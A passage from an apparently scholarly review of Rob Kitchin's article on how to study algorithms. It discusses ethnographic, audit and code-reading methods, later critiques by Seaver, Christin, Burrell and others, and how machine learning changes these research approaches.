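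Kitchin gives two reasons why researchers cannot work out an algorithm's effects from its design. Programs contain errors, so they do not always do what their designers meant. Even without errors, a program's effects depend on circumstances, including how people respond to it. If MyQ.ie predicted a short wait, for example, many users might set off for the office at once and make the queue long. The prediction could then be wrong even though the formula was sound, and only someone who watched the queue would find out.

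Kitchin's sixth approach is therefore to observe and interview people as they use an algorithm, asking what they think it is doing, how they feel about it and how they try to get round it. One of the two studies he cites is a 2011 article by Marc Lenglet about how algorithmic trading, in which programs place orders on financial markets, is reshaping financial regulation. Kitchin cites it as an example of research on how algorithms change the way organisations work, but does not report what Lenglet found.

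The other example is a 2013 conference paper by Amro Al-Akkad and colleagues on technology in crises. Kitchin uses it to show how people repurposed mobile and web applications after the Haiti earthquake to coordinate the disaster response, remap the country and donate money. This is good evidence that a designer's intention does not determine what a program is for. It is weaker evidence about algorithms in particular, because the relief effort also depended on working phones, volunteers and donors.

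Kitchin promises to appraise the strengths and weaknesses of every approach, but he names no drawback for this one, which has at least two. Close observation takes so long that researchers can usually study only a few places, which may not be typical. Researchers also struggle to separate an algorithm's effect from other influences. Suppose a brokerage hires more compliance staff in the year it starts using trading software. The software may be the reason, but so may a new law or a recent fine. An observer in an office cannot control conditions this way that someone testing a website's outputs can, by changing one thing and holding the rest steady. Comparing brokerages that adopted the software in different years would help, but it would require much more fieldwork.

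Both problems affect one of the best later studies of this kind. In *Beyond opening up the black box*, Geiger (2017) drew on more than a decade of editing Wikipedia, including building a bot and spending thousands of hours on articles and discussions. The paper opens with a professor who wanted to reword parts of the Wikipedia entry about them. Geiger advised them to register an account under their own identity, propose the change on the entry's discussion page, and add the tag {{request edit}}. A program called AnomieBot looks for that tag and within minutes adds the request to a central list, where an experienced volunteer can find it. The list had 87 requests one day in May 2015. The professor lost interest on hearing how much effort was involved.

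AnomieBot handles these requests in a simple way, and nearly all of Wikipedia's code is public. The professor did not know how Wikipedians do things, and Geiger argues that this is a separate kind of obscurity, which publishing code does not remove. In a blog post about the findings, *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*, Geiger suggests asking for whom a system is open, and adds that even newcomers who can program must learn how code works in Wikipedia's own culture. This matters for Kitchin's first obstacle, access, because a company could publish all its code and still leave most people unable to challenge a decision.

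The story of the professor is weaker evidence about what the bot does to newcomers. Geiger describes it as a composite, and one person's reaction could not show how many others give up. Geiger's 2014 article gives a better sense of scale. It reports that by 2011, bots sent about a third of new editors their first message, and Wikipedia's rules allowed those bots to write only about something the editor had done wrong. It is also unclear whether AnomieBot put the professor off. Most of the steps come from Wikipedia's rules on conflicts of interest and would remain without the bot. The bot requires one extra tag and may save weeks of waiting for somebody to notice the request. Researchers could compare how long requests with and without the tag wait for an answer, though people who know about the tag probably also write better requests.

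## How other researchers have used and criticised the article

### Citation and use

Researchers have cited Kitchin's article often. Exaly, a website that compiles citation counts, lists 537 citations for it and ranks it fourth among his works in *List of Publications by Year in descending order* (1 February 2024). Exaly lists 447 citations for a 2017 article by Seaver and 1,074 for a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, both of which are relevant to the criticisms discussed below.

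Academic Influence's undated profile, *Rob Kitchin*, lists 554 citations for the article and 19 for its 2014 working-paper draft. The profile dates both entries to 2014, so some of the 554 may be citations of the draft.

A citation count gives a passing mention of Kitchin the same weight as a study built on his six approaches. Lowrie (2023), in *Lowrie Tutorial Bibliography*, wrote that nobody could tell the story of the social study of algorithms without Kitchin's work, but this is general praise and accompanies a different article, on big data. The article on algorithms is on the critical algorithm studies reading list of the Social Media Collective, a research group at Microsoft. The listing makes the article easier for students to find, but doesn't show how they use it.

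The legal philosopher John Danaher made fuller use of Kitchin's article. *How to Study Algorithms*, a 2015 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarised the draft as a practical guide for researchers, with four obstacles and six methods. The published article has only three obstacles. Danaher said he was only summarising, and he did not try any of the methods. To explain why researchers should combine them, he recalled the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches a different part of the same animal.

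In the change log of a research project called "wikifilters", Vaseva recorded adding notes on the article to her files (*Add notes on Kitchin paper (critical studies of algorithms)*). The entry is good evidence that she read the article for work in progress, but not that it changed how she did the work. Kitchin and three colleagues carried out his fifth approach in a study of Irish planning systems, which shows that it is feasible, but not that anyone outside his circle has taken it up.

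Kitchin's concepts are harder to trace than his methods because several scholars were using similar concepts at the time. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, cites Gillespie, Seaver and a group that includes Lenglet when she describes algorithms as sociotechnical assemblages. The spread of the idea is therefore weak evidence of Kitchin's influence.

### What social scientists have been studying

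To measure the field as a whole, Ambrosio and De Falco (2025), in *Studying Algorithms in Social Sciences*, searched Scopus and Web of Science on 1 October 2024 for English-language articles that mentioned algorithms or artificial intelligence in places such as the title or abstract. They kept articles published since 2013 in selected social science journals. This left 4,762 records, or 3,982 after they removed duplicates and incomplete entries. The yearly total was 85 articles in 2013 and grew by about 27% a year, which implies roughly 925 in 2023.

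Many of these articles do not study algorithms in Kitchin's sense. The two journals with the most articles in the sample, *Social Network Analysis and Mining* and *Scientometrics*, together published 534 of them. Ambrosio and De Falco point out that researchers writing in these journals also discuss algorithms as tools for analysing something else.

For a closer reading, Ambrosio and De Falco selected every available article from 2024 and the 100 most cited from 2023, then kept only those whose methods drew, even indirectly, on actor-network theory. This approach, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, traces how people and things act on one another. They were left with 29 studies of what AI systems produce and 71 of the people involved with them. Most studies in the first group tested outputs, as in Kitchin's third approach, while those in the second relied mainly on interviews, observation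 and questionnaires. Because the review uses only these two categories, it cannot show how many researchers read source code or joined a team of programmers.

One of the studies of outputs was much more thorough than Mahnke and Uprichard's earlier test, in which they typed queries into Google in two countries. Ulloa and colleagues searched for images on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex from three places, with two browsers and in two rounds. If they ran every combination, each search term produced 48 sets of results. They compared neutral terms such as "intelligent person" with gendered ones, and found images biased against women. Varying the place, browser and date separately gave them a much better chance of distinguishing a lasting pattern from a chance result of one search.

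Ambrosio and De Falco also reported a "complete absence" of specific interest in the techniques that researchers use to study algorithms. This can't be literally true, because the articles by Kitchin, Seaver and Christin are all about technique and appeared in journals on the review's list. The finding rests largely on keywords, and Ambrosio and De Falco removed expressions for technical procedures before analysing the text. Some names of methods remained, including "sentiment analysis" and "ethnography", but the removal may have made interest in technique look rarer than it was. A safer conclusion is that few authors made method their main subject.

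### Research without access

Seaver (2017), in *Algorithms as culture*, argued that algorithms are "multiples", unstable objects that people create through the different ways they deal with them. Danaher's story, by contrast, has only one elephant. Computer scientists treat an algorithm as an abstract procedure, and campaigners for accountability treat it as a closed box that somebody should open. In a bank, a credit score may be a formula to the programmer, a red or green light to the clerk, and a reason to cancel a credit card to the customer. Seaver thinks researchers can study all this from outside, without first finding the one true algorithm or getting permission to see it.

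He also objected to audits, which test an algorithm's outputs. In a passage that Christin quotes, he argued that audits help create the black box because they treat the inside of the algorithm as unknowable. A researcher who collects only inputs and outputs may stop asking who built the system and what they argued about.

As an alternative, Seaver proposed "scavenging", or piecing together evidence from many scattered places. According to a passage quoted by the blog inkdroid (2018), he combined off-the-record chats with engineers, press releases and his contacts' social media posts. He also listened in the hallways at conferences, where people from different companies compared their work as far as confidentiality allowed. Some interviewees kept to their company's official account, while others told him more after several meetings. He advised researchers to record how they obtained each piece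 of information, since a refusal or a non-disclosure agreement is itself evidence about the company.

Kitchin agrees with much of this. He drew on Seaver's earlier work, and his fifth approach also uses scattered sources. But Kitchin concludes that studies with access to both the code and the people who write it may be the most illuminating, while Seaver designed his tactics for researchers who never get that access.

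Which of them is right depends on the question. Seaver recommended scavenging to researchers interested in the lasting culture around algorithms, rather than the exact configuration of one algorithm at one moment. Christin reports that Seaver later found engineers describing music and video recommendations as a way of "trapping" users, which nobody could learn from the code. But if a lender's customers want to know whether it deducts points for living in a certain district, the code or a well-designed test is much better evidence than a remark overheard at a conference. Off-the-record remarks are also hard for other people to check.

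Calling algorithms "multiples" also creates a difficulty. A customer may think the bank marked her down for her age when the program never uses her age. Her belief still matters, because it may stop her from applying again, but she is mistaken about the program. To be able to say so, researchers need something like Danaher's single elephant, at least for the part of the system that calculates the score.

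Audits can also do more than Seaver's criticism suggests, because even one that treats an algorithm as a black box can lead to more argument about the system. Christin describes how ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, used freedom of information requests to obtain more than 10,000 files on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists compared the files with scores from COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and accused its owner of discriminating against African Americans. They also published the data, which academics then used to propose different measures of fairness.

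Bucher (2018), in *Neither Black nor Box*, questioned a different assumption, that algorithms always matter, and argued that they become important only in particular settings. Her argument is a useful qualification to Kitchin's survey of how widely organisations use algorithms, because an algorithm can be widely used and still make little difference in most of the places that use it.

Christin accepts that ethnographers often cannot see the code, and offers three ways to work around this. In the first, which she calls "refraction" after the way light bends between materials, the researcher watches what changes when a program enters an organisation. Christin studied software that shows journalists in American and French newsrooms how many people are reading each article. Some newsrooms dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback from readers.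 Kitchin argues that algorithms are contingent, and refraction gives researchers a practical way to observe this.

Her second method is comparison, which she and Sarah Brayne used to study predictive software in police departments and criminal courts. The police used it mostly to gather and track information on possible crimes and suspects, and the courts used it to sort defendants into levels of risk. Legal professionals often found their software mysterious, but police officers did not find theirs especially opaque. Police departments, which are more hierarchical than courts, applied the predictions more strictly.

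Christin says that such comparisons can reveal the "inner workings" of algorithms, however secret they are. Her example doesn't establish that, because it shows what the programs are for and how people treat them, but not how any program calculates a score. The software and the organisations also both differed, so their effects are hard to separate. If a researcher could find a court that changed its software but kept the same judges, it would make a better test.

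The third method, "triangulation", uses algorithms to help collect evidence. For example, an ethnographer who has interviewed people in one town can enter the main topics from those interviews into a search engine or a social network to look for people with different experiences. This could help the researcher decide when to stop interviewing. Ethnographers usually stop when new interviews only repeat what they have already heard. One risk is that the search engine leaves out people who would have said something new.

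### Models that learn their own rules

Kitchin's approaches suit programs whose rules somebody wrote down. A trained model's behaviour comes from numerical values that a computer has adjusted to fit data, so there may be no written rule to find. Burrell made this problem prominent in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). As Christin explains, Burrell distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by readers' lack of technical training, and by machine learning itself. Burrell wrote that a computer that learns to classify things does so "without regard for human comprehension". Christin added the size of many systems as another cause of opacity.

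Kitchin's article already covers secrecy, people's lack of training and size. He mentions programs that learn, but only as an example of how algorithms change. That misses the main difficulty, because a model is just as hard to understand after it has stopped learning.

An invented example shows what source code leaves out. Two lenders use the same program. It multiplies an applicant's income, in tens of thousands of euros, by one number and their years at their current address by another, then adds the results. Anyone who scores at least 10 gets a loan. Training on past loans set these numbers to 3 and 1 for the first lender, and to 2 and 3 for the second.

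| Applicant | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000, 1 year at address | 9 + 1 = 10, approved | 6 + 3 = 9, rejected |
| €20,000, 3 years at address | 6 + 3 = 9, rejected | 4 + 9 = 13, approved |

The two lenders use identical code but reach opposite decisions. Because there are only two numbers, a reader who has them can still see that the second lender favours people who stay in one place. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can have billions of such numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

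Reading code is therefore the approach that needs the most change. The source code still shows how a model was built and what its makers trained it to do, but researchers also need the training data and the numbers the model learned from it. Comparing two versions of the code may reveal nothing, because retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing the code. Christin mentions a partial substitute, the "model card", a short document in which developers report measures such as how biased a model is. Researchers can learn from it how often a model fails a certain group, but usually not why.

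The method of testing outputs carries over more easily, as long as researchers repeat their tests. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, complain that humanities scholars often condemn a whole system because of one bad answer. They give the example of critics who built arguments on image generators drawing hands with too many fingers, a fault that was then corrected in newer models.

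Chance is a further problem, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it gets a question wrong 10% of the time, a researcher who asks once will probably see no error, but one who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). A researcher can't tell from a single wrong answer whether the chatbot fails 10% or 90% of the time. Asking 100 times would easily distinguish the two, but only for that question and that version of the model.

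Offert and Dhaliwal go too far when they say that algorithm critique "works only for deterministic systems" (those that always give the same output for the same input). Kitchin had already allowed for chance and recommended repeated experiments. Offert and Dhaliwal's criticism applies better to scholars who ignored that advice.

Offert and Dhaliwal are more persuasive about the "black box". They concede that nobody can easily work out what a neural network does from its learned numbers. But a commercial AI system usually contains more than one network, along with an interface, hidden instructions and parts of earlier models, and researchers can investigate the history of much of this. Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking of the system as a "pipeline", through which data and models flow and combine, rather than a fixed stack of components. This fits Kitchin's fifth approach well. A researcher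 tracing a chatbot's assemblage would study the sources of its training data and the models it was built on, as well as the laws, firms and money on Kitchin's list.

None of Kitchin's six approaches quite covers examining a trained model from the inside. Researchers can record how the model's internal values respond to different inputs, then alter some of those values and see whether the output changes. Suppose a lender's model never receives an applicant's district, but a researcher suspects that it infers the district from where the applicant shops. An internal value that rises for one district would show that the model contains this information. If changing that value also changed the decisions, this would be evidence that the model uses it. Offert and Dhaliwal are wary of explainable AI, the field that develops tools for such work, because they think it benefits from making models seem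 mysterious. That is a reason to check the field's results, but a critic who refuses the tools has to guess at what happens between input and output. The method also requires access to the model's learned numbers, which companies often keep secret.

Approaches that involve the makers need less change. Researchers who document their own work can record which data they used, how they labelled it and when they stopped training. Interviewers can ask developers about the same choices, but developers may be unable to explain a particular decision the model makes because they never wrote a rule for it. Interviewers should also speak to people other than programmers. Christin describes the data annotators and content moderators whose low-status work technology companies often conceal, and models can be trained to copy these workers' judgements.

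Kitchin's sixth approach, watching people use algorithms, hardly needs to change for machine learning. If a clerk overrules a lender's program whenever she knows the applicant, an observer can see this whether a programmer wrote the program's rules or a computer learned them from data.
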